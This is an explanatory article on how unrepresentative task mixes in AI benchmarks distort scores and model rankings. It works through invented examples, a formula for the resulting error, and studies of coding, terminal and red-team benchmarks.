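# Unrepresentative Test Tasks in AI Evaluation, and How Adversarial Sampling Finds Them

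## What a test score says about real use

To evaluate an AI system, someone assembles a set of tasks, runs the system on each one, grades the results and reports the average. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many developers reuse. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and safety teams cite them when deciding whether a model is fit for release.

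All of these readers care about work that is not in the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is a form of prediction, because calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will do acceptably on tasks it has not yet met. Universities similarly use exam results to predict how applicants will do in their studies. The prediction assumes that the tasks in the test resemble the tasks in use, though this is seldom stated alongside the score. That assumption can be false even when every task is well made and every grade is correct.

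### Two mixes of tasks

Suppose a software company has to choose a coding assistant. Its developers will ask the assistant to fix bugs, add features, explain old code, review changes and run commands. Each such request is a *task*. (Usage varies: Burden keeps "task" for a whole family of problems, such as solving mazes, and calls the single maze an instance.)

A *task feature* is a property of a task that someone can know before any system attempts it, such as the programming language, the length of the request, the tools required, or whether the task asks for a repair or an explanation. Whether the assistant succeeded is not a task feature. Difficulty counts only if it is estimated in advance, as when a developer guesses that a job will take an hour. The share of models that failed the job is not a feature, because nobody knows it until the models have tried.

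A *subdistribution* is all the tasks that share some feature, such as requests to explain existing code. A system can perform very differently on different subdistributions, and an average hides this. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the subject areas of 19 language-model benchmarks. Evenness varied widely between benchmarks, and where it was low, the overall score was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model was.

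The *test distribution*, written Q, is the mix of tasks that an evaluation's items in effect come from. Few benchmark builders define a pool of tasks and draw from it at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. When a benchmark relies on such data, Q is whatever mix the source had, including properties that nobody chose. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that reuses the questions shows little about how well a model handles large numbers.

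The *target distribution*, written P, is the mix of tasks the system will be given in the real use that the evaluation is meant to describe. For the software company, P is the mix of requests its own developers will type.

An assistant's test score can differ from its success rate in real use solely because the test has a different mix of tasks. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) used a language model to sort developers' messages to a coding agent into 16 task types, and applied the same sorting to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks come from issues in software repositories. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark but about 45% of the messages. A hypothetical assistant that succeeds on 80% of features and fixes and 50% of everything else would score 0.94 × 80 + 0.06 × 50, or 78.2%, on the benchmark's mix,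 but its success rate in use would be 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 50, or 63.5%.

Buyers usually compare two assistants, so they care about the *gap*, the difference between the two systems' average scores on the same tasks. The gap also depends on the mix of tasks. If assistant A leads B by six points on bug fixes and trails it by five on explanations, B scores higher overall when the test contains enough explanations.

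*Coverage* is separate from the weights. A test has coverage if it contains at least some tasks of every kind that occurs in real use. If a test has too few explanation requests, an analyst can weight them more heavily, but if it has none, evidence about explanations has to come from somewhere else. A benchmark's title is a poor guide to its coverage. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) observe in *BenchBrowser* that a "poetry" benchmark may never ask for a haiku. No test can completely cover the uses of a system that accepts any request in ordinary language. Burden points out that people can combine tasks at will (an equation solved in Latin verse, say), and that the number of test items needed to keep coverage at a fixed level grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which tasks vary. In practice, evaluators have to decide which kinds of task matter and check coverage of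 those.

### Noise, bad grading and the wrong mix

A score can mislead for several reasons, and criticism of benchmarks often runs them together. Three of them need different remedies.

*Noise* comes from having too few tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how much scores typically vary between draws. For tasks graded right or wrong, it is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. A score of 78.2% on 731 tasks, the size of SWE-Bench Pro's public set, has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus three points. Four times as many tasks would halve the width of that interval.

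The simple formula for the standard error assumes that tasks are drawn independently. One multilingual mathematics test has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each, and Miller found that accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error. Running each question several times averages out the system's own inconsistency, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. To compare two systems, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question. Systems tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the noise cancels.

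*Bad grading* means that the grade on a task does not reflect whether the system did the task well. For example, SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of repository issues, grades an assistant's code by running automated tests on it. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks and removed those with an unclear issue description or tests of the wrong scope, which left 500. On the removed tasks, an assistant could do reasonable work and still fail because the description left out something the tests required. Bad work can also pass. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, describe applications that perform every operation the tests check but lack the buttons a user would need to reach those operations. A score also stops measuring skill if the system saw the answers during training. Somebody has to repair the grader or replace the tasks to fix these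 problems, because adding more tasks with the same defect does not help.

*The wrong mix* means that Q differs from P. If every item is clear, every grade is correct and the sample is enormous, the score can be accurate for the tasks in the test but still not measure performance on the mix of tasks in real use.

Adding tasks from the same source reduces noise because the average of a growing sample approaches the average of the distribution it comes from, which here is Q. In the invented example, the interval around 78.2% on 731 tasks already excludes the 63.5% that the company's developers would experience. With a hundred times as many tasks from the same source, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 points either way around the same wrong figure, so the larger test would mainly make readers more confident in that figure.

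Survey researchers have seen this happen in a case where the right answer was known. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys on COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. One collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 it overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey was wrong partly because it included too few people whose education ended at high school. They made up 39% of US adults but 21% of the survey's weighted sample, and people without a degree were less likely to have had the vaccine.

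The 17 points are not a clean measurement of the effect of a wrong mix of respondents. The three surveys did not word the question identically, and *Big data, big problems*, a reply from the same year, objected that surveys go wrong for reasons other than who answers them. It also objected that no single number sums up whether a survey suits every purpose. Still, it follows from arithmetic that a larger sample does not remove the error caused by a wrong mix.

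Repeated runs don't make up for missing questions either. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places a benchmark's questions on a scale from easy to hard and examines when the benchmark can detect that a model has improved. It proves that if the improvement could lie entirely within a range of difficulty with no questions, no number of repeated runs on the existing questions guarantees better than chance odds of detecting it.

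NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because it allows for the luck of which questions the test happened to include. But a universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark is still Q. Neither figure measures performance on P, the tasks of real use, so the statistics do not support reading "generalized" as "in real use".

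The official guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) ties the number of test items to statistical power, treats coverage of the relevant tasks as a separate step, and calls for checking automatic graders against human judgement. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. It defines construct validity as whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, and external validity as whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world. A wrong mix of items could be classed under either term. It threatens external validity, as do unrealistic prompts and missing tools, but Bean and colleagues treat unrepresentative items as a weakness of construct validity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*,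 says more directly that a safety claim based on tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output must meet two separate conditions: enough trials, and test inputs that match those in deployment.

### Representative of what?

Real use differs by product, group of users and period, so each has its own P. Slinko and colleagues applied their 16 task types to long sessions from their own company's products and from three public collections of coding conversations, and the mix of types differed visibly across the four sources. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that its builders should name a target use and measure that.

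Even within one company's products, the mix of tasks changes over time. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that personal matters account for around 35% of conversations with its Claude assistant on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. At weekends, requests to its coding agent also shift from backend architecture and data storage towards games and automated trading. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The mix also changes over several months. In the March edition, Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% of traffic on Claude.ai in November to 19% in February. Test tasks drawn from a single week of logs may therefore not represent use at other times.

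Usage data also depends on which accounts a company includes. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only messages from individual ChatGPT accounts. It omits enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company warns that this probably leaves business and technical uses underrepresented. The data gives the right P for studying how individuals use ChatGPT, but it is close to useless for a bank that wants an assistant for its programmers, even with millions of messages.

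Not every test has to imitate everyday traffic. Burden notes that evaluators may deliberately weight a test towards the cases they consider most important, and a safety team has good reason to fill its test with rare, dangerous requests. The mistake is to read the resulting score as a measure of ordinary use. Calling an evaluation "representative" is therefore incomplete without stating which product, whose requests and what period it represents.

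Once evaluators have named the target, they have three main ways to check whether the test differs from it in ways that matter. They can draw a random sample of real tasks and examine both the tasks and the systems' performance on them. They can give a language model tasks from both sources and ask it to find features that differ between the two sets. Or they can search the test for an adversarial subset, a selection or reweighting of its tasks that makes the reported result look as weak as possible within stated limits, and then ask whether real use might resemble that subset.

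## How a different mix of tasks changes which system wins

Changing the mix of tasks changes each system's overall score. Whether it also changes which of two systems wins depends on how the gap between their scores varies across task types.

### An example with invented success rates

Suppose the software company choosing a coding assistant tries two, A and B, on three types of request. The success rates in this table are invented.

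| Type of task | A | B | Gap (A − B) | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 60% | 50% | +10 | 55% | 19% |
| Bug fix | 50% | 48% | +2 | 39% | 26% |
| Explaining code | 60% | 75% | −15 | 6% | 55% |

The shares are rounded from those that Slinko and colleagues measured, except that the last row covers every request that was for neither a feature nor a fix. Explanations alone were only 6.1% of messages.

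On the test, A scores 0.55 × 60 + 0.39 × 50 + 0.06 × 60, which is 56.1%. The same calculation gives B 50.7%, so A leads by 5.4 points. When the tasks are weighted by their shares of real use, A scores 57.4% and B scores 63.2%, so A trails by 5.8 points. A's score hardly changes, but B's rises by more than 12 points because the type of task B does best grows from 6% of the total to 55%.

B overtakes A once explanations make up more than about 31% of requests, if features and fixes keep the same ratio to each other as in the test. The company can choose well without knowing its exact mix, since a rough count of the developers' messages could show whether explanations exceed that share.

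### The formula for the error

Let k be a type of task, qₖ its share of the test, pₖ its share of real use, and dₖ the gap between A and B on tasks of that type. We assume for now that dₖ is the same in the test as in real use.

The overall gap on the test is the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by its share:

Gap on the test = Σ qₖ·dₖ

The gap in real use has the same form with the other shares:

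Gap in real use = Σ pₖ·dₖ

Subtracting one from the other gives the error that a reader makes by taking the test's gap for the real one:

Error = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)·dₖ

In the example, features contribute 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 points, fixes 0.13 × 2 = 0.26, and explanations −0.49 × −15 = 7.35. The total is 11.2 points, the difference between A trailing by 5.8 and leading by 5.4. Explanations account for about two thirds of the error.

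A wrong mix can cause an error in the comparison only if the gap between the two systems varies across task types. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences qₖ − pₖ add up to zero. If A leads by five points on every type, the formula gives an error of five times zero, and A leads by five points under any mix.

The error is at most the share of tasks that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other, multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps for any task type. In the example, that limit is 0.49 × 25, or about 12 points, so the actual error of 11.2 is close to the worst case. If the gaps varied by only four points between types, the same change of mix could shift the overall gap by at most about two points.

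A test with an unrepresentative mix of tasks can give scores that are far off for both systems and still rank them correctly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A completes 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, while B completes 85% and 45%. On a test with 80% short tasks, A scores 82% and B scores 77%. If only 20% of real tasks are short, their success rates in use are 58% and 53%. Both test scores are 24 points too high, but A leads by five points either way. The test would be good enough for a buyer who only has to pick one of the two, but it would mislead a manager who wants to know whether the better one is reliable enough to use.

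Changing the mix of tasks can reverse which system wins overall only if each system is better on at least one type of task. If system A is better on every type, it also has the higher average under any mix the two systems share. A can be better on every type and still have the lower average if the two systems' mixes differ, which is known as Simpson's paradox. This could happen when a company compares success rates in its own logs, if its developers gave A the hard jobs and B the easy ones. Running both systems on the same tasks prevents it.

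### Differences inside a type

So far the gap on bug fixes has been the same in the test as in real use. It may not be, because "bug fix" covers both a misspelled variable and a fault that takes a week to find. Keep dₖ for the gap on the test's tasks of type k, and write eₖ for the gap on the real tasks of that type. The full error then has two parts:

Error = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)·dₖ + Σ pₖ·(dₖ − eₖ)

The added part is the *within-type term*. Suppose the company's developers write vaguer bug descriptions than those in the test, and A fixes 44% of their bugs instead of 50%, while B still fixes 48%. A's gap over B on fixes then drops 6 points, from +2 to −4. Since fixes are 26% of real use, the within-type term is 0.26 × 6, or about 1.6 points, and A trails B by 7.4 points overall instead of 5.8.

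The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955. In machine learning, the two parts often have other names. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which deals with a single model whose performance changes between two settings, calls them covariate shift and outcome shift.

How finely an analyst sorts the tasks determines how much of the difference counts as a difference in the mix and how much as a difference within types. If the company splits bug fixes into those with clear reports and those with vague ones, some of the difference within bug fixes becomes a difference in the mix. So a test that matches real use on a few broad types can still give a wrong comparison.

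There is evidence that differences between tasks of the same type can matter when systems are nearly tied. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) searched five established benchmarks for questions that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, after adjusting for the models' abilities. Within each subject and difficulty band, they kept the half of the questions that favoured particular families least, and weighted them so that every band counted as much as before. The mix of subjects therefore stayed the same while the questions within each subject changed.

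The overall rankings barely moved. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), was between 0.900 and 0.948. Zheng and Yang also looked at pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point. On four benchmarks, between 30.9% and 47.1% of those pairs swapped places, while random subsets of the same size and composition typically reversed only 11.4% to 25.2%. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the chosen questions reversed no more pairs than random ones did. Because the questions were chosen deliberately and without real usage data, these figures show how easily near ties can flip, not how often a typical user would get a different answer.

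### When a type is missing from the test

An analyst who knows the real shares can correct the part of the error that comes from the task mix by giving each test task an *importance weight*, pₖ divided by qₖ. In the example, each explanation task would count about nine times as much as it does now (0.55 / 0.06). If the test contains no explanation tasks, qₖ is zero, so the weight is undefined and there are no results to apply it to.

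If the test in the example had left out explanations, the company could calculate only part of A's lead in real use. Features and fixes would contribute 0.19 × 10 + 0.26 × 2, or 2.4 points. Explanations would contribute 0.55 times a gap the company hadn't measured. A would lose overall if it trailed by more than 4.4 points on explanations. The test results would allow any gap from −100 to +100 points, so A's overall lead could be anywhere from −53 to +57 points.

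Rescaling the shares of features and fixes to total 100% gives a definite answer, with A ahead by 5.4 points. But this assumes that the gap on explanations equals the average gap on the other two types, and in the example the gap on explanations is −15 points.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky study why a model performs worse on a new population. One example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on people in West Virginia, and it was right 70% of the time there but 61% of the time in Maryland. To explain the drop, they used a "shared" population that gives most weight to kinds of people common in both states and none to kinds found in only one. Comparing the model's performance on this population let them separate three causes: more of the familiar but difficult cases, a changed relationship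 between a person's characteristics and employment, and poor performance on people who were rare or absent in the original data. For the third, they suggest collecting new data on the missing groups.

### How uneven are real systems?

The mix of tasks would matter little if each system performed about equally well on everything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked this with HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model performs. For each of 36 models, they first sorted a benchmark's questions into clusters on which the model gave similar predictions.

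Let wᵢ be the share of questions in cluster i, aᵢ the model's accuracy on that cluster, and μ its accuracy overall. Each cluster receives a weight proportional to

wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

where b controls how quickly the weight falls as a cluster's accuracy moves away from the average. After scaling the weights mᵢ to add up to 1, HARMONY is their entropy, −Σ mᵢ log mᵢ, divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters. It runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that the clusters are similar in size and that the model does about equally well on them.

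The value also depends on cluster size, so a low value does not always mean uneven skill. With clusters of 55%, 39% and 6%, a model equally accurate on all three would get only 0.79.

To see whether unevenness affects scores, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were very similar to others and scored the models again. Accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with high HARMONY, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research and has low HARMONY. The comparison is somewhat unequal because they removed a larger share of questions from the uneven benchmarks. The shifts are also in each model's own score, and if two models are strong and weak in the same places, both scores can change a lot while the gap between them stays the same.

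### Rankings that moved

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) was one of the earlier studies to reweight language-model benchmarks and check whether the rankings changed. It used 8 to 14 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, on each of four benchmarks.

Siska and colleagues first checked whether models tended to succeed and fail on the same groups of prompts. They compared the real results with a version in which each model's results were shuffled across prompts, which preserves the model's average but destroys any pattern. On every benchmark, prompts were more similar in the real results than in the shuffled ones by at least some of their measures. A benchmark with many prompts from one such group in effect counts the same strength or weakness many times. The researchers then grouped the prompts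 by these patterns and changed how much each prompt counted, for example by keeping a single representative of each group. This moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking.

They also tried 100,000 random sets of prompt weights. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models swapped places in about half of them. On a news summarisation benchmark, the top two swapped in less than 0.01%. The ANLI result is weak evidence about the effect of the task mix. Drawing a random weight for each prompt is a standard way to estimate sampling noise, called the Bayesian bootstrap, and a reversal in half the draws means that the two models were practically tied on that benchmark.

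The rank changes from grouped prompts are more relevant but also limited. The prompts were grouped by which models got them right rather than by a feature of the task, so a company could not count how often each group occurs in its own logs.

*BenchScope* (2026) reweighted whole benchmarks rather than single prompts, drawing 10,000 random sets of weights for a ranking that combined six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Some draws put nearly all the weight on one benchmark, which few users would want, but the leader still changed in 19% of draws when the weights varied less. Dropping MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, moved the leader to fourth place, although the old and new rankings were very similar overall (τ = 0.946).

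Random weights show what could happen under some mix, but a buyer wants to know about a particular one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) comes closer to that by labeling the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other features, so that users can assemble a test with the mix they want. In 29.5% of pairs among 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports.

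The same work built English test sets of 1,000 questions using four recipes. One copied the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type their own prompts and vote on the answers. On average, a model's score varied by 3.4 points between recipes. The overall ranking stayed broadly the same, but individual models changed places. For a hypothetical legal chatbot, a test built from legal questions that require reasoning and free-form answers ranked Qwen3-30B first. A general test ranked it second, behind Qwen3-Next-80B.

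### Six kinds of agent work

Much of this evidence comes from models answering questions, but in *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents, which carry out a job and leave behind files or other results. They chose 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks and sorted them into six groups by whether the input was text alone or included other media such as images, and whether the work took one step, several steps, or several steps with tools. They ran 42 models in the same agent software, 30 through commercial services and 12 on their own hardware.

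No model was best at everything. Four different models came first in at least one group:

| Group (number of tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, single step (20) | 96.0 | 96.1 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Text, several steps (87) | 82.8 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 83.6 |
| Text, several steps with tools (55) | 70.6 | 71.3 | 65.0 | 59.8 |
| Multimodal, single step (20) | 70.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
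| Multimodal, several steps (26) | 94.2 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 75.0 |
| Multimodal, several steps with tools (25) | 67.6 | 62.9 | 53.2 | 42.4 |

Sol leads Astra 81.2% to 80.3% across all the text tasks, while Astra leads 78.0% to 75.7% across the multimodal tasks. Text makes up about 70% of the benchmark, so the two are practically tied overall. By these figures, Sol would score higher for a user with more than about 72% text tasks, and Astra for a user with fewer.

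The text results for Sol and Opus 5.5 resemble the invented example. Opus 5.5 leads by 3.1 points on single-step tasks and 0.4 on multi-step tasks, but trails by 6.3 on tasks that need tools. Tool tasks are a third of the benchmark's text tasks, so Sol wins on text overall. If tool tasks made up less than about 13% of someone's text work, and the other two kinds kept their relative proportions, Opus 5.5 would win.

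These crossing points are too precise to act on. With 55 tasks in the group, 6.3 points equals three or four tasks, and Sol's lead over Astra on text is about one and a half tasks out of 162. The differences between GPT-5.5 and Astra are larger. GPT-5.5 is ahead by 20 points on single-step multimodal tasks and behind by 25 on multimodal tasks that need several steps and tools, but the two groups have only 20 and 25 tasks. Liu and colleagues also chose the benchmark's mix of tasks rather than measuring it in use. They warn that their overall results may depend on this mix and should not be read as a universal ranking.

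### Rankings that stayed put

Even in *OmniStepBench*, Astra, Sol and Opus 5.5 take the top three places on both text and multimodal tasks, though in a different order. The top rankings have changed even less in other benchmarks.

In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, changing the mix of questions affected scores more than ranks. The questions come from five sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points, but the best and worst models kept their places throughout. For three of the five sources, τ was 0.970 and no model moved by more than one place. Removing the PMR-Reddit source changed the ranking most. One model moved five places and τ fell to 0.758, which means that about 12% of model pairs changed order. Giving every level of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy.

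*NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving blockchain tokens, had the same top three models under three different weightings. Its tasks fall into 41 clusters, and removing any one of them moved no model by more than two places. However, removing one particular cluster put Opus 5.5 in first place, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

The formula helps explain this stability. A model that is much stronger than another usually leads it on most types of task, so a new mix is unlikely to reverse their ranking. These checks can also change the mix only slightly. Removing one of 41 clusters shifts about 2% of the weight on average, compared with 49% in the invented example, and the upper limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

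For someone choosing between the top two systems, a high τ across a whole leaderboard is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Most pairs on a long leaderboard are far apart and would keep their order under almost any mix of tasks. Zheng and Yang found that at most 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed, even on benchmarks where a third or more of the near ties did. Buyers tend to choose among near ties. Each of these checks could also only reweight or remove tasks already in the benchmark, so a ranking that passes them all may still change when users bring a type of task that the benchmark lacks.

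## Where test tasks have been found to differ from real ones

Benchmarks leave out or over-represent some kinds of task, usually as a side effect of practical decisions about where to find items, how to grade them and how much to tidy them up. Several studies have measured how these decisions change the mix of tasks. Few have measured the effect on scores, and fewer still have checked whether a different system would score highest.

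### Items that were easy to collect

Bean and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how builders choose items. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and divided the rest among 29 experts, who answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. Besides the 12.3% of benchmarks that relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, another 27.0% relied on it for some of their items. (The paper's recommendations give 27.0% as the share for all such benchmarks, so the total is either 39% or 27%.)

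Of the 445 benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers someone's question. Reuse can spread an unrepresentative mix of tasks from one benchmark to another. If three benchmarks take their questions from the same exam, they all omit what it omits, so agreement between their rankings is weaker evidence than it appears.

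A random sample represents only the pool it was drawn from, which may differ from the tasks people really bring to a model. One benchmark in the review tests how well models turn informal text into academic prose, using samples from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Even a random sample from that source may look quite different from what people paste into a chatbot when they want help with their writing.

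The review covers how builders chose their items but not how models scored on them, so its findings are not enough to tell whether convenient items bias scores, comparisons or both. The AIME exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so it probably makes most models look better at arithmetic than they are. It would distort a comparison only if one model handles large numbers much better than another. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. Its classifications are somewhat uncertain. On 46 papers that the experts reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

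### Work that a program can grade

Automatic grading favours tasks whose result a program can check. SWE-Bench Pro runs software tests on an assistant's code, which can show that a bug is gone or that a new feature behaves as specified, but not whether an explanation is clear. Slinko and colleagues add that it is unclear how to check a plan or a code review automatically.

One study covered about 14,000 messages from 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains programming tools. Less than half of the messages asked for new features or bug fixes, which dominate SWE-Bench Pro. In the rest, engineers asked the agent to explain the project's code, answer general programming questions, plan, review, reorganise code or run commands, among other things. The difference is probably due partly to the source of the benchmark's tasks, since people often open issues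 in a repository to report bugs or ask for features.

Real sessions can also involve several messages from the engineer, while SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent one detailed description of the job. In a third of the JetBrains sessions, the engineer sent at least three messages, often moving from one kind of request to another, such as from a new feature to a question about existing code and then to a review. The researchers concentrate on these long sessions and describe them with three distributions: the number of messages per session (L), the types of task (T) and the transitions from one type to the next (R).

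Their TaskFlow Alignment Score, or TFAS, measures how closely a benchmark matches real sessions in all three respects. For each distribution k, let Pₖ be its form in real use and Qₖ its form in the benchmark. Their similarity is

Sₖ = 1 − JSD(Pₖ, Qₖ)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, average the two distributions to get a third, M, and then average how far each of the two lies from M:

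JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. TFAS is the geometric mean of the three similarities, on a scale from 0 to 100:

TFAS = 100 · (S_L · S_T · S_R)^(1/3)

The formula multiplies the similarities, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. SWE-Bench Pro in its original form scores 0 against the long sessions because its tasks all have one message and the sessions all have at least three.

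A fairly high similarity score can hide a large difference. Suppose an analyst sorts requests into two groups, one for features and fixes and the other for everything else. The first group then makes up about 94% of the benchmark but only about 45% of real requests. Nearly half of the benchmark's weight is in the wrong group, but S_T is still 0.77. TFAS also doesn't account for how systems perform, so two benchmarks with the same TFAS can mislead a buyer by very different amounts.

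To bring SWE-Bench Pro closer to real sessions, Slinko and colleagues had a language model split each description into three messages that the agent receives one after another. The split had to preserve every requirement, and the software tests stayed the same. They kept 700 of the 731 public tasks and added questions about the project's code to 255 of those. Splitting alone gave a TFAS of 59.6, and adding the questions raised it to 77.8.

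They then ran four models three times on each version. Splitting the request roughly doubled the cost of a task. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between runs of the same model. A company that budgets from the one-message version could therefore underestimate its costs by about half if its developers reveal their requirements gradually. The pilot found no clear evidence that the one-message success rates would mislead the company, or that a different model would have the highest success rate. But with three runs per version and no significance tests, its results can't rule out a modest change.

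The pilot also could not show what happens when the missing types of work are added back. The split tasks require the same features and fixes as the originals and differ only in how the request is delivered. The added questions restore one missing type, explanations. Each of the four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of these questions correctly, as judged by another model. Planning, review and the other missing types are still absent. The mismatch could therefore bias both scores and comparisons, but the study did not measure either effect.

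The shares of each type are also approximate, because a language model sorted the messages and the researchers had no human labels to check it against. When they tried three models on the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on about 76% of labels on average.

### Work that people recorded

Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark, tests agents in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Experts write its tasks. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that such experts tend to favour difficult puzzles over routine work. Some builders go further and keep only tasks that models have failed. For comparison, Chu and Hu's team collected 80,870 terminal sessions that developers had recorded and published on the website asciinema, and used language models to turn some of them into 1,530 tasks with automatic graders.

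The new tasks fall into 18 categories. According to Chu and colleagues, Terminal-Bench severely underrepresents several of them, including managing software containers, automated release pipelines and cloud infrastructure. The reference solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in Terminal-Bench.

The figure for commands probably exaggerates the difference. Terminal-Bench has only 241 distinct tasks, so a collection six times as large would contain many more rare commands even if both were drawn from the same mix of tasks. Release pipelines and cloud infrastructure are uncommon even in *TerminalWorld*, with 14 and 26 tasks respectively. Container management is a larger omission, since it accounts for 12% of the new tasks.

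*TerminalWorld* is also not a random sample of terminal work. Its tasks come from recordings of terminal sessions, most of which are planned demonstrations without the false starts of an ordinary working day. The researchers dropped about 27% of the recordings because they involved full-screen or graphical programs. They later dropped sessions that they could not rebuild or check automatically, so ease of grading shaped this benchmark too. Fewer than 2% of the recordings became tasks.

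Chu and colleagues tested eight models on 200 of the tasks, which they had checked by hand. Average success ranged from 87.5% on setting up software environments to 28.1% on improving performance, so the mix of categories strongly affects a model's overall score. The evidence that the mix also affects how models compare with each other is weaker. Kimi K2.6 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on scripting by 46.9% to 37.5%, despite doing worse overall, but that difference amounts to about three tasks.

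Across the eight models, scores on Terminal-Bench and TerminalWorld correlated at only 0.20. Chu and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench scores predict success on real terminal work poorly. But with eight models, the usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79.

The models also ran under different conditions on the two tests. For Terminal-Bench, the researchers used scores published by developers. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's own agent software and very high reasoning effort, and 53.5% on *TerminalWorld* with different software and medium effort. Without GPT-5.5, the correlation between the published figures for the two tests rises to 0.57. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of different tasks from that of different settings.

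### Hostile prompts and ordinary use

A test that matches everyday traffic contains very few rare requests, even those that matter a great deal, such as commands that destroy data. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing these separately and reporting the results separately. Safety teams' collections of hostile prompts, written to provoke harmful output, are tests of this kind.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of hostile prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more similar to one another than to the chat queries. On a measure that counted shared words, with more weight for distinctive ones, similarity was about 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and chat queries. A second measure, which used a neural network to compare meanings, gave 0.19 and 0.055.

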